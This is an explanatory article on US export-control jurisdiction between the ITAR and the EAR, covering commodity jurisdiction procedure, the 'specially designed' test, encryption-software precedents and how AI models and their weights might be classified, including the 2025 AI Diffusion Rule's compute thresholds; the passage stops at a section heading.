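# Commodity jurisdiction under ITAR and EAR and the classification of AI models

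## Which agency controls an export, and how is that decided?

United States export law sorts goods, software and technical information between two lists. The State Department keeps the United States Munitions List (USML), which covers weapons, other military equipment, and related data and services. The Commerce Department keeps the Commerce Control List (CCL), which covers dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) and some less sensitive military ones. Commodity jurisdiction (CJ) is the procedure for deciding which list governs an item when there is doubt. Most of its history concerns hardware such as aircraft parts and gun sights, but the same sorting applies to AI models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department created an entry, 4E091, for the weights (the numerical parameters a model learns in training) of the most advanced models.

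Two lists exist because two bodies of law treat exports differently. The Arms Export Control Act makes the arms trade a matter of foreign policy. According to *Purpose and Definitions* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the Act gives the President power over exports of "defense articles" and "defense services", which the President has delegated to the Secretary of State. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the resulting International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR, 22 CFR parts 120 to 130).

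The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR, 15 CFR parts 730 to 774), which cover far more items than the ITAR and restrict most of them less. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, nearly everything in the United States, and nearly everything of US origin anywhere, is "subject to the EAR". The main exclusions are published information and items that another agency exclusively controls.

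### What turns on the choice

A company that makes defense articles in the United States must register with DDTC, even if it makes them only once and never exports anything. The EAR have no general registration requirement. Under the ITAR, every export of a defense article needs DDTC's approval or a specific exemption, whatever the destination. An item subject to the EAR can sometimes be exported without a license, because the requirement depends on the item's classification, destination, recipient and end use.

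The difference between the ITAR and the EAR is especially large for China. Section 126.1 of the ITAR lists China as a proscribed country, which means the State Department's policy is to deny licenses, and exporters generally cannot use the ITAR's exemptions. Under the EAR, licensing for China depends on the item and the buyer, and many ordinary goods ship without a license.

The choice also affects whom a company can put on a project. Both sets of rules define an export as sending an item out of the United States in any manner. Both also cover a "deemed export", which happens when someone inside the country releases controlled technical information to a foreign person. The EAR applies this rule to technology and source code, but not to object code (the compiled form that a machine runs). The ITAR applies it to technical data, which includes software directly related to defense articles.

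The two regimes then attribute the release to different countries. If the recipient is an engineer in Texas on a work visa who was once a citizen of China and is now a citizen of Canada, BIS treats the release as an export to Canada, because it looks to the most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR, every citizenship the person holds or has held counts, so the same release is an export to both Canada and China.

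Neither regime controls information that is already public, but they define "public" differently. Under the EAR, unclassified technology or software is "published" once the public can obtain it without restrictions on sharing it further, and posting it on an open website is enough. The ITAR uses the term "public domain" for published information that is generally accessible through listed channels, such as bookstores, libraries, patent offices, open conferences in the United States and university research. Unlimited release in any other form qualifies only after the responsible government department approves it. The ITAR list has no separate entry for posting a file on the internet.

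The last big difference concerns foreign products that contain American parts. The EAR have a *de minimis* rule, a threshold below which US content does not bring a foreign-made product under American control. The threshold is generally 25 percent of the product's value, but 10 percent for a short list of embargoed and terrorism-designated countries. A German firm whose $1 million machine contains $200,000 of controlled US components can normally ship it to Brazil without regard to the EAR, but not to Iran. No threshold applies to some sensitive content, including most formerly ITAR-controlled military parts when the product is bound for a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

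The ITAR have no such threshold. A defense article stays under State's control even as part of a civilian product, however small its share of the product's value. DDTC had long interpreted the rules this way, and the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), which reorganized the definitions, added that interpretation to the text.

Processing speed does not clearly favor either agency. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. DDTC averaged 39 days on applications involving South Korea over three years, slightly below a 43-day average, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *DDTC Denied Just 3 Korea Export Applications Over Last 3 Years* (2025). The two agencies handle different mixes of cases, so the figures allow only a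 rough comparison.

### The munitions list comes first

Exporters normally classify their own items. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warns in its *Deemed Exports FAQs* that an exporter remains liable for violations that result from a wrong classification, even after using the agency's own decision tool. Exporters must check the lists in a set sequence, called the order of review, which always begins with the USML. If the USML describes the item, the exporter does not go on to the Commerce list.

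Section 120.11 of the ITAR directs the exporter to start from the item's general characteristics, find the right USML category, and then look for a specific entry. For example, an exporter of a coil spring from the firing mechanism of a towed howitzer would look in Category II, which covers guns and armament above .50 caliber, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *The United States Munitions List*.

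An entry can cover an item in two ways. It may enumerate the item, that is, name or describe it. Category II enumerates breech blocks for howitzers, so a howitzer's breech block is a defense article and its review is over. Or the entry may be a catch-all, which covers unnamed parts if they are "specially designed" for something the list does name. Paragraph (j)(4) of Category II does both: it names firing mechanisms and then adds their specially designed parts and components. Nothing in the category names a spring, so only the catch-all could cover it. (Where two entries fit, the enumerated one wins.)

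"Specially designed" has a technical meaning, which section 120.41 sets out in two stages. In the first stage, an item is provisionally specially designed if it meets either of two conditions:

- As a result of its development, it has properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the performance or function that the entry controls.
- It is a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software for use in or with a defense article.

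The EAR use nearly the same test, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* illustrates the first condition with a garage door opener. Although an opener could send a signal to an explosive charge, its short range and simple encoding are not the properties that make a detonation device work, so it is not specially designed as one.

The second condition is very broad, since almost anything bolted into a howitzer meets it. The exclusions in the second stage therefore do much of the sorting. They apply only to parts, components, accessories, attachments and software, and the two regimes differ slightly:

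| Ground for exclusion | ITAR, section 120.41(b) | EAR, section 772.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier ruling | A CJ determination placed the item under the EAR | A CJ determination, or a BIS classification cleared by State and Defense, placed it in EAR99 or in an entry that does not use "specially designed" |
| Simple hardware | Fasteners, washers, springs, wire, solder and the like | Same |
| Match with an existing part | Same function and performance, and equivalent form and fit, as a part used in a commodity that has reached production and that the USML does not enumerate | Same idea, but the other product must be one that neither list enumerates, or one under anti-terrorism controls only |
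| Development for mixed use | The developer knew it would serve both enumerated defense articles and commodities off the USML | The developer knew it would serve both items on the CCL and uncontrolled or lightly controlled ones |
| General-purpose development | The developer had no particular commodity or type of commodity in mind | Same |
| Development for low-control items | No such ground | The developer knew it would serve EAR99 items only, or those together with items under anti-terrorism controls only |

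A company can use the grounds that depend on the developer's knowledge only if it has proof from the time of development, such as design documents, marketing plans or contracts. Knowledge here includes awareness that a use was highly probable.

The howitzer spring meets the second condition of the first stage because it is a part for use in a defense article. The simple-hardware exclusion then exempts it. That exclusion applies to springs of any shape, so it does not matter that the manufacturer wound this one for a single gun. A custom-machined lever from the same mechanism is not covered by that exclusion, so it is a defense article unless another exclusion applies.

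### The Commerce list, from military entries down to EAR99

Because the spring is not on the USML, the exporter turns to the *Commerce Control List Order of Review*, a six-step procedure in a supplement to the EAR. Each entry on the CCL has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives one of ten categories, and the letter after it gives one of five product groups, which include equipment (A), software (D) and technology (E). The Commerce Department created 4E091 for model weights, which places them in category 4 (computers) and group E (technology).

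*Steps 1 and 2* are to find the category and the product group. Gun parts fall in category 0, which covers nuclear materials and miscellaneous items. A spring is a physical component, so its product group is A.

*Step 3* is to check the CCL's military and space entries, which take priority over the rest of the CCL, much as the USML takes priority over the CCL as a whole. The "600 series", whose codes have a 6 as their third character, covers munitions items. The "9x515" entries cover spacecraft, related items and some radiation-hardened electronics. Many of the items in both groups were once on the USML. The relevant entry here is 0A602, for guns and armament, which does not list springs.

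*Step 4* covers the catch-all paragraphs of those same entries, which usually end in ".x". The exporter again applies the "specially designed" test, now in its EAR version. The spring meets the first stage because it is a part for a listed weapon, but the simple-hardware exclusion again releases it.

*Step 5* is to review the remaining ECCNs in the product group in order, applying the same test wherever an entry uses the term. None describes a plain steel spring.

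*Step 6* classifies an item as EAR99 if it is subject to the EAR but fits no ECCN. The howitzer spring falls into this category, which is the least restrictive in the system. Most EAR99 goods can leave the country without a license, although a prohibited destination, user or use can still create a license requirement.

These answers can go out of date because the government moves items between the lists. In 2020, it transferred most non-automatic and semi-automatic firearms from State's control to Commerce's (GAO, 2025).

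### Asking for a ruling

An exporter who has reviewed the USML and is still unsure whether it covers an item can request a formal determination under section 120.4, *Commodity jurisdiction*, in the Code of Federal Regulations. Exporters can also use this procedure to ask State to reconsider an item that the USML already covers, though the department must give Congress at least 30 days' notice before it removes anything from the list.

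The applicant files Form DS-4076 electronically and need not be registered with DDTC. Anyone may apply in principle, but the department generally accepts requests only from the original manufacturer or someone the manufacturer has authorized, on the ground that the manufacturer knows the item's development history and past sales. If the manufacturer no longer responds, the applicant can explain that in a letter, and DDTC decides case by case whether to proceed.

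Several members of the public objected to this limit in early 2026, arguing that it stops citizens from alerting DDTC to unlicensed arms exports. The State Department replied in its *30-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection* (2026) that a CJ request is the wrong way to report such exports and that it takes tips by email and telephone. In the same notice, it estimated about 300 CJ requests a year, at four hours of work each. That is very few compared with the 30,500 license applications at BIS, which fits a system where exporters do nearly all the classifying themselves.

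The evidence concerns the item itself. Under section 120.12, *Commodity jurisdiction determination requests* in the Code of Federal Regulations, DDTC weighs the following:

- form and fit, which for a physical item mean its configuration and materials and its ability to connect with other items
- function and performance capability
- the history of the product's design, development and use, with specifications, brochures and similar documents

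For software, "form" means the design, logic flow and algorithms, and "fit" means the ability to interface with a defense article. According to *Commodity Jurisdiction*, a set of training slides from the trade-compliance association ICPA, DDTC returns commodity jurisdiction requests with insufficient information "without action", which leaves the applicant with no ruling.

DDTC consults the Defense and Commerce Departments, and other agencies and industry where appropriate. It must give the applicant a preliminary response within 10 working days of a complete request. If DDTC has not ruled after 45 days, the applicant may ask in writing for expedited processing, but no outcome takes effect by default. There is little public data on actual waiting times. *DDTC Launches License Statistics Tracker* (Miller, 2025) describes a tracker, launched in July 2025, that reports monthly volumes and average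 processing times for commercial arms sales licenses rather than commodity jurisdiction requests.

An applicant who loses can appeal within the State Department, first to the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Defense Trade Controls, who must answer within 30 days, and then to the Assistant Secretary for Political-Military Affairs. Section 120.20 also treats administering the arms statute as a foreign affairs function, outside review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging agency decisions.

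A ruling that another agency has jurisdiction takes the item out of the ITAR until a change to the USML or a later ruling supersedes it. It can also protect the item under Commerce's rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm that a part State once placed in EAR99 does not become "specially designed" under the newer definition. A ruling that the item falls under the ITAR is also binding, and it brings registration and licensing requirements. This is one reason the ICPA slides tell potential applicants to "be careful."

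### Why a BIS classification does not settle jurisdiction

BIS runs its own classification service, whose answers are easily mistaken for jurisdiction rulings. A company describes up to six items and recommends an ECCN for each. BIS then determines which ECCN each item falls under, or that it is EAR99. BIS gives the result a tracking number, called a CCATS number after the system that issues it.

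When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classifies an item, it assumes the company has already established that no other agency has exclusive control of it, and does not check. Section 748.3 of the EAR, in BIS's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, bars anyone from citing the classification, its number, or a BIS advisory opinion as evidence that the government has found the item subject to the EAR. If the USML covers a part, it still does so even if a BIS letter calls the part EAR99.

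For some borderline "specially designed" cases, the Commerce, State and Defense Departments review the classification together and must reach consensus. Their decision can release a part from a catch-all entry on the CCL, but under the regulation it is still not evidence of jurisdiction, even though State took part. That evidence can come only from a CJ determination.

### What makes something a defense article

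Section 120.3 of the ITAR sets out the general policy behind the individual USML entries. State may designate an article or service as a defense article or defense service if it meets the criteria of the USML or provides performance capabilities equivalent to those of an article already on the list. A product can therefore qualify even if no entry exactly describes it.

The section also says that State "shall" in the future determine that something is a defense article or service if it provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage" that warrants control. DDTC considers the item's function and performance and how other countries control similar items, including through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-country agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods. State then places the item in Category XXI, the USML's residual category, until the department writes a specific entry.

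Under a note to section 120.3, the buyer's intended use after export, military or civilian, is not by itself a factor in deciding whether the ITAR apply. A howitzer sold to a museum is still a defense article, and an ordinary power supply does not become one because an army buys it. The purpose for which someone developed a part does matter, because the "specially designed" exclusions for mixed-use and general-purpose items depend on it. The buyer's end use can also matter under the EAR, where a military or weapons-related use can create a license requirement for an item that otherwise needs none.

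## When would an AI model count as a munition?

The USML has no general entry for AI models, but a model can still fall under the ITAR in four ways. A USML entry may describe what the model does. The model may be software or technical data directly related to a defense article. State may place it in Category XXI, the residual category for unlisted articles. Finally, a company's work on a model for a foreign customer may be a defense service. General web and preprint searches found no public CJ ruling on an AI model, but they did not cover the determinations DDTC posts. For now, the answer has to come from the text of the rules and older rulings on software.

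### Entries that describe what software does

Several entries in the Code of Federal Regulations cover functions that an AI model could perform:

| USML entry | What it covers | Limited to "specially designed" items? |
|---|---|---|
| VIII(h)(8) | Flight control that changes an aircraft's path to reduce risk from hostile threats, without pilot input | No |
| VIII(h)(12) | Drone flight control and vehicle management systems with swarming capability | No |
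| IX(b)(4) | Software that can model or simulate battle management, military test scenarios or the effects of listed weapons | No |
| XI(a)(5)(i) | Command, control and intelligence systems that network certain defense articles | Yes |
| XI(b) | Electronic systems and software for intelligence purposes that collect or analyze information from the electromagnetic spectrum | Yes |
| XII(c)(6)(iii) | Multispectral imaging systems that automatically classify or identify military or intelligence targets | No |
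| XIII(b)(3) | Military or intelligence codebreaking systems and software | No |
| XIII(i) | Software for designing stealthy platforms or predicting radar signatures | No |

The last column matters because the exclusions for mixed-use and general-purpose development apply only where an entry uses the term "specially designed". XI(b), which uses the term, covers a model that a contractor builds to sort intercepted radio traffic for an intelligence agency, but probably not a speech-recognition model built for call centers, even if the same agency later buys it.

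Other entries depend on who paid for the work or whether it involves classified information. Category XI(a)(7) covers developmental electronic systems that the Defense Department funds under contracts dated July 1, 2015 or later. It exempts systems in production, systems that a CJ determination has placed under the EAR, and systems that the contract identifies as being for both civil and military use. A clause in a research contract can therefore decide which agency has jurisdiction. Several categories also cover any system "being developed using classified information", and Category XVII covers classified articles that no other entry describes. A model tuned on classified intelligence reports would very likely fall under the ITAR, even if its function were ordinary.

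### Related software, unlisted articles and services

Most USML categories have a paragraph for technical data directly related to the articles they list. Section 120.33 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines technical data to include information required to design, build, operate or repair a defense article, and software "directly related" to one. Software includes algorithms and support programs for design, testing and diagnosis. A model built only to diagnose faults in a fighter's radar would qualify as technical data even though it controls nothing on the aircraft. The definition does not specify how close the relation must be.

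The State Department can place an article in Category XXI, even if no existing entry covers it, by deciding that it meets the section 120.3 test of military or intelligence advantage. The director of DDTC's policy office makes the decision, and designations need the Defense Department's concurrence. A general-purpose model with great military value would most likely come under the ITAR this way.

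Defense services include helping a foreign person design, modify, operate or use a defense article. An American company that tunes a targeting model for a foreign army's missile launcher performs a defense service, even if it works abroad, uses the army's own model and data, and exports no file. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* (2026), a guide that cites no rulings, also counts advice on targeting systems as a defense service.

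Tuning a payroll model for the same army involves no defense article, so this part of the definition does not apply. A separate part covers military training of foreign forces, including advice and training aids, where "training" means teaching people. A chatbot that coaches foreign soldiers in tactics could fall within it. The CJ procedure can be used for questions about services as well as articles.

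### Three models through the order of review

Suppose a developer builds a general-purpose language model to write text and code for any customer, with no particular weapon or other product in mind. No USML category describes the model. It is not required for any defense article or directly related to one, and the developer's records would support the general-purpose exclusion from the catch-all entries. The review therefore moves on to the CCL. A sale to a foreign army does not change this, because intended use alone does not decide jurisdiction.

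One entry, Category IX(b)(4), leaves some doubt about whether it covers language models. It includes software that "can be used to" simulate battle management, and a capable language model can play the role of a general's staff in a war game. Read literally, however, the entry would also cover a spreadsheet. A narrower reading is more natural because the entry is in a list of simulators, within a category on military training equipment. Only a commodity jurisdiction determination could remove the doubt.

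Suppose a contractor trains the same model further on controlled drawings and test reports for a missile's guidance system, so that engineers can ask it design questions. Category IV lists missile guidance systems and, in paragraph (i), the technical data directly related to them. The drawings remain technical data after the training, so showing them to a foreign engineer is a deemed export. The tuned model is design software for a defense article, so it is technical data too. The base model's civilian origin does not change this, because paragraph (i) does not use the term "specially designed". The original base model stays under Commerce's rules.

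The answer is less clear if the contractor uses the same documents to tune a model that only corrects the format of engineering reports. Because that function has no direct relation to missiles, jurisdiction would depend on whether the weights themselves contain controlled data. The contractor would need a CJ determination to be sure.

The third model flies a swarm of twenty drones. Category VIII(h)(12) defines swarming capability by what the drones do:

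- They operate without human input, interacting to avoid collisions and fly in formation.
- They can adapt in real time to changes in the "operational/threat environment" or, if they carry weapons, coordinate targeting.

A model that does all this and reroutes the group when an enemy jams one drone's signal fits the entry. If the company exports the weights without the rest of the control system, they are still software directly related to a defense article. The model would remain subject to the ITAR even if it had a civilian purpose or were installed in a farm drone.

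A light-show fleet that follows preplanned paths falls outside the entry because it does not adapt. A crop-spraying fleet that coordinates itself and adjusts to gusts is a candidate for a CJ request, since it is unclear from the entry whether weather counts as a change in the "operational/threat environment".

### Do weights contain their training data?

The ITAR do not directly address whether the format-correcting model is a defense article. Under section 120.31, a defense article includes technical data "recorded or stored in any physical form", as well as "models, mockups or other items that reveal technical data". The models in that phrase are presumably physical replicas, but "other items" is broad. The word "reveal" suggests a practical test of whether someone can get the controlled data out of the model.

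If a prompt makes the missile model reproduce a guidance parameter from the drawings, its weights reveal that parameter, even though nobody could find it by reading the numbers. The same is true of a compressed file. If no prompt recovers anything, the case for calling the weights technical data is much weaker, because the definition of technical data does not cover everything derived from such data. By contrast, USML Category XIII(b)(4), which covers certain systems that move data between security domains, includes "all previous or derived versions".

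Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote in 2026 that technical data under the Wassenaar Arrangement could "conceivably" include trained models. His test would be whether the model is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance. He notes that arms makers often assemble and label their own training data, which makes this easier to show. Basic learning algorithms would usually fail the test even when the finished model passes it.

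According to an article on British law from the barristers' chambers 3PB, a model would be controlled technology only if it meets a listed specification or conveys information necessary for a controlled item. Friling Law applies a looser standard that would cover weights that "reflect" a controlled system's characteristics, but 3PB's "convey" is closer to the ITAR's "reveal".

A model can also produce controlled information that it never saw in training. The Law Reform Institute, a research group, tested public models from four leading American developers with the help of a former commodity jurisdiction analyst. Its Just Security article, *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, reports that every model produced information that was likely ITAR technical data in at least one USML category. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to defeat the models' safeguards.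 They did not build anything to check the answers, so the test does not show how accurate the information is.

The ability to produce technical data is too broad a test for a defense article. All of those commercial models would meet it, and the exception for public information would not always cover them, because a model can combine scattered public facts into something nobody has published. A missile engineer can also work out a controlled design on request, and the ITAR regulate what the engineer discloses. The institute's argument is also about outputs, since it would treat the company that deploys the model as the exporter of what the model writes. The claim that weights themselves are technical data is strongest when the developer trained on controlled data and a user can extract it. DDTC would have to decide how much a user must be able to extract, and it has published no authoritative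 guidance on model outputs either.

### The encryption cases

The nearest precedent is encryption software, which the State Department treated as a munition until 1996. In February 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked for a CJ determination on *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier whose final part prints encryption source code. In its March 2 reply, *Request for Commodity Jurisdiction Determination* (1994), the department told him that the book was in the public domain and outside its jurisdiction, but that the ruling did not cover two disks of source code mentioned in the book.

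Karn then submitted a disk. It held the source code printed in the book, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). State consulted the National Security Agency, Commerce, and Defense, and in a second *Request for Commodity Jurisdiction Determination* (1994), dated May 11, it ruled that the disk was a defense article. Karn appealed twice within the department. The State Department (1995) rejected his final appeal and confirmed that the disk belonged in Category XIII(b)(1), for cryptographic software.

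In court, the government argued that the book merely informed a reader, while the disk could make a computer encrypt. Karn replied that there was no significant functional difference between them. In March 1996, the court dismissed his challenge to the designation because the Arms Export Control Act bars judicial review of decisions to designate items as defense articles. It considered his constitutional claims and rejected them.

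In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in California, asked the State Department about Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, and a paper describing it. The department ruled that Snuffle was a defense article. He then submitted five items separately, and the department claimed jurisdiction over all five in its *Request for Commodity Jurisdiction* (1993). Bernstein sued on free speech grounds. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that source code is speech and that the ITAR's licensing system for encryption software was an unconstitutional prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking).

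President Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption to Commerce by executive order just before Judge Patel's December ruling, as she recounted in a later opinion. Military encryption stayed on the USML. Karn (1997), in *updated web pages in my case*, reported that Commerce had classified his disk under ECCN 5D002 and still required a license. James Lewis, the Commerce official who signed that decision, wrote that the new rules fully satisfied the Constitution and cited Karn's defeat in support. Patel disagreed and struck down Commerce's encryption rules in 1997. An appeals panel upheld her ruling in 1999, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rules, and the appeals court never settled the constitutional question.

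### How far the precedent reaches

The cases established that the government can control intangible code. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* makes this point about the June 2026 restrictions on two Anthropic models. The government's argument about function also applies better to weights than it did to Karn's disk. A programmer can read source code to learn how a cipher works, but people export weights to run them, and almost nobody reads billions of weights to learn an idea. A developer would therefore find it harder than Bernstein did to argue that the file is speech.

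The analogy with encryption software fails because Category XIII of the list already named cryptographic software when Karn and Bernstein applied, so State only had to apply an existing entry. For a general-purpose model, State would have to interpret an existing entry broadly, write a new one or use Category XXI. A language model is also harder to match to an entry because it has thousands of functions, rather than one main function like an encryption program.

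Karn's book escaped control because it was already published. This is of limited help to open-weight developers because the ITAR do not list internet posting as a public-domain channel. If a model's weights were technical data, its developer might need government approval before releasing them.

### Munition or dual-use?

The argument for classifying an AI model as a munition is based on its military effect. In a 2025 Federal Register rule, the State Department wrote that it maintains the USML to cover articles that provide a critical military or intelligence advantage. A commercial model could provide one whatever its developer intended, and civilian marketing would not exempt it. Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker add in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that militaries are already repurposing commercial models, which weakens any distinction based on a product's civilian origin.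 They conclude, however, that it may be necessary to insulate military AI systems and personal data from commercial foundation models, which is a different remedy from munitions status. A limited search found no author who argues outright for putting general-purpose models on the USML.

In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2026) accepts that AI can augment weapons but treats commercial AI as a dual-use technology under the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR. Cremean wants regulators to weigh unconventional uses of commercial AI against practicality. Brockmann warns that controls on all widely applicable models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. The Law Reform Institute argues that restrictions on outputs could impair American models' ability to compete with those of Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which face no comparable limits.

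The effect on staff may be the most concrete objection. The institute notes that foreign nationals make up a substantial part of the American AI workforce in key technical fields. If a company's main model were a defense article, sharing its technical data with those employees would require State's approval or an exemption. The policy of denying licenses for China would apply even to former Chinese citizens. The institute recommends technology control plans, which combine access limits, staff screening and logs. Universities and defense contractors already use such plans, but usually for particular projects rather than for a product that most of the organization works on.

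Classifying an AI model as a munition could also hinder safety testing and slow the work of finding out how dangerous the model is. According to Lawfare, the ITAR's rules on technical data already complicate AI evaluations for biological weapons risks, where even an informal discussion with a foreign colleague about weaponizing anthrax can cause difficulty.

The free speech objection is harder to assess. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, find that the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs, and that the Constitution significantly constrains proposals to license models. Developers could use this analysis to challenge a broad licensing rule, but the result is hard to predict because the judges in Karn's and Bernstein's cases disagreed.

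The practical objections are much weaker against narrow entries. Brockmann suggests adding specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, to the control lists, with technical parameters that make classification easier. The USML's swarming entry is already roughly like this, since it describes a military capability and does not cover other drone software. In January 2025, the government placed the most advanced general-purpose models under Commerce's controls, with an entry based on the computing power used in training.

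## How did the Commerce Department classify model weights in 2025, and what became of the rule?

An early Commerce control on AI software was narrow and temporary. In January 2020, BIS created ECCN 0D521 for software that trains neural networks to analyze satellite and aerial imagery, and required a license for every destination except Canada. Entries of this type last one year and can normally be renewed no more than twice. BIS renewed this one in 2021 and 2022, so the software has probably reverted to EAR99.

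The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created ECCN 4E091, an entry for the weights of general-purpose models. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips. It took effect on January 13, 2025, two days before it appeared in the Federal Register, and companies had until May 15 to comply.

### Why weights and not architecture

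A working model needs both an architecture, which is the arrangement of its mathematical operations, and weights. BIS controlled only the weights. It reasoned that architectures and supporting code are often public, and that reverse-engineering them may be much easier than training new weights. An architecture without trained weights produces meaningless output, so a foreign military that had everything else would still lack a usable model. Training the weights of an advanced model takes several months and thousands of advanced chips, which the United States already restricted.

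BIS also thought weights were unusually dangerous to lose. Anyone who obtains the file can copy it and send it anywhere, so a single theft could be irreversible. They can also more easily remove the developer's safeguards, such as those that stop a chatbot from helping to build a biological weapon.

The argument is strong on weights but less convincing on training methods, which are also valuable and which 4E091 did not cover. In the same document, the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that proprietary algorithmic advances let closed-weight developers get more capability from the same computing power.

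### How to count to 10^26

ECCN 4E091 covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations". Parameters were any values the model learned in training, including weights and biases. Operations were the mathematical steps of initial training and all later training, such as fine-tuning. Collecting and curating the training data did not count toward the threshold.

A technical note to the entry shows how to estimate the total. In a simple network with N parameters, each piece of training data requires about 2N operations to produce an output and 4N to adjust the parameters. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations. For a language model, D is the number of tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

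| Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | At or above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^11 | 3.4 × 10^13 | 1.02 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 5 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| 5 × 10^10 | 3.4 × 10^13 | 1.02 × 10^25 | No |

The last row could describe a model with 5 × 10^11 parameters that uses only a tenth of them on each token. Many large models work this way, so a model's size alone is not enough to tell whether it reaches the threshold. Fine-tuning also adds to the total number of training operations, and another 10^25 operations of it would bring the second model's weights to the threshold.

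Another note covers models trained on the output of other models. Without it, a developer could train a large model, use it to generate training data, and pass its abilities on to a smaller model below the threshold. The note applies when more than 10 percent of the training operations use unpublished data from a single model. The developer must then also count the operations used to generate that data and, if the source model's weights are unpublished, the operations used to train it.

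Suppose a company trains a new model with 4 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on unpublished text generated by a closed-weight model. That closed model took 7 × 10^25 operations to train and another 10^24 to generate the text. The rule counts all of these operations, so the new model's total is 1.11 × 10^26, which exceeds the 10^26 threshold. If the source model's weights were public, the rule would not count the operations used to train it, and the total would be 4.1 × 10^25.

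### Why open-weight models were exempt

The entry did not cover published weights, in keeping with the EAR's general exclusion of published information. BIS also gave a policy reason, which was that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also valued the access that open weights give to small companies and AI safety researchers.

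A private model built on a published one was also exempt unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of a moving benchmark, whichever was higher. (The preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the entry has 2.5 × 10^25.) For example, if a company added 2 × 10^25 operations to a published model of 9 × 10^25, the new model would be exempt, although the total is above 10^26. If the company added 3 × 10^25, it would normally need a license to export the weights.

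The moving benchmark also exempted some closed models. It was the number of operations needed to match the most advanced published model, using the most efficient published training methods. A closed model trained with fewer operations than the benchmark was exempt, even if its training took more than 10^26. BIS reasoned that nobody would have reason to steal a model weaker than one they could download. An exporter applying the test could rely on guidance from BIS or opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or ask BIS for a classification.

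The exemption applied wherever the open model came from, so a sufficiently strong release by a Chinese developer would have raised the threshold for American companies. That makes sense if the aim is to control only what rivals cannot already get, but it also means that decisions made in China would have partly determined the scope of the American control.

Because the rule exempted published weights, a developer could post its most powerful weights online without a license but needed one to send the same file privately to a single customer in Brazil. The exemption also avoided the free speech dispute in Bernstein's encryption case, which concerned a license requirement for publishing code. That dispute could return if a future rule covers open weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues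 that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections.

### Who needed a license

Exporting weights covered by 4E091 required a license for every destination in the world. BIS planned to presume approval for 18 partners: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and 11 other European countries. It planned to presume denial for everywhere else, including Poland, India and Brazil. (One passage of the preamble applies the presumption of denial to every application, but the detailed description limits it to destinations outside the group.)

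A license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization removed much of this burden for companies based in the United States or the 18 partners. They could receive weights without a license anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. An American developer could therefore store its weights in its own data center in Singapore, but a Singaporean company could not use the exception to receive weights, even at a site in Germany.

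The exception applied only if the storage site met security conditions, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces. The company had to keep the weights on devices that no other organization used and limit how fast data could leave through every interface to them. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, that interface had to be a narrow, well-defined one, such as a service that only answers prompts. A model with 5 × 10^11 parameters stored at two bytes each takes up about a terabyte, so this stricter condition would apply to interfaces that allow about 63 kilobytes per second or more, which is much slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

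Because 4E091 was a technology entry, giving a foreign employee in the United States access to the weights would have been a deemed export. The rule waived the license requirement for employees of companies based in the United States or the partner countries, so a Chinese citizen at an American AI company could have kept working on its main model.

### Weights made abroad and in the cloud

The rule also covered some weights that never passed through the United States. It did this with a foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to items made abroad with American technology or equipment. BIS treated a data center like a factory and its advanced chips as major components of that factory. If the chips were subject to the EAR and fell under certain ECCNs, any 4E091 weights the data center produced were also subject to the EAR.

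This rule would have applied to a French company that used such chips in Paris to train a model with 1.02 × 10^26 operations. The company could have shared the weights with a German company under the license exception, but it would have needed a US license to send them to a customer in Brazil. The weights would have remained under the rule even if the company had trained the model further on chips outside US control.

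For cloud providers, BIS added a "red flag", a warning sign that obliges a company to look more closely at a transaction. It applied to any provider that helped train a 4E091 model for a customer that was headquartered, or whose parent company was headquartered, outside the United States and the partner countries. BIS was concerned that an American subsidiary would train the model in the United States and then send the weights to its parent company. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If the customer did, the provider had to apply for any required license or tell the customer to do so. A provider that ignored the red flag risked liability for aiding and abetting a violation.

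The rule put no new restrictions on using a model through an application or a programming interface.

### Does training compute track military relevance?

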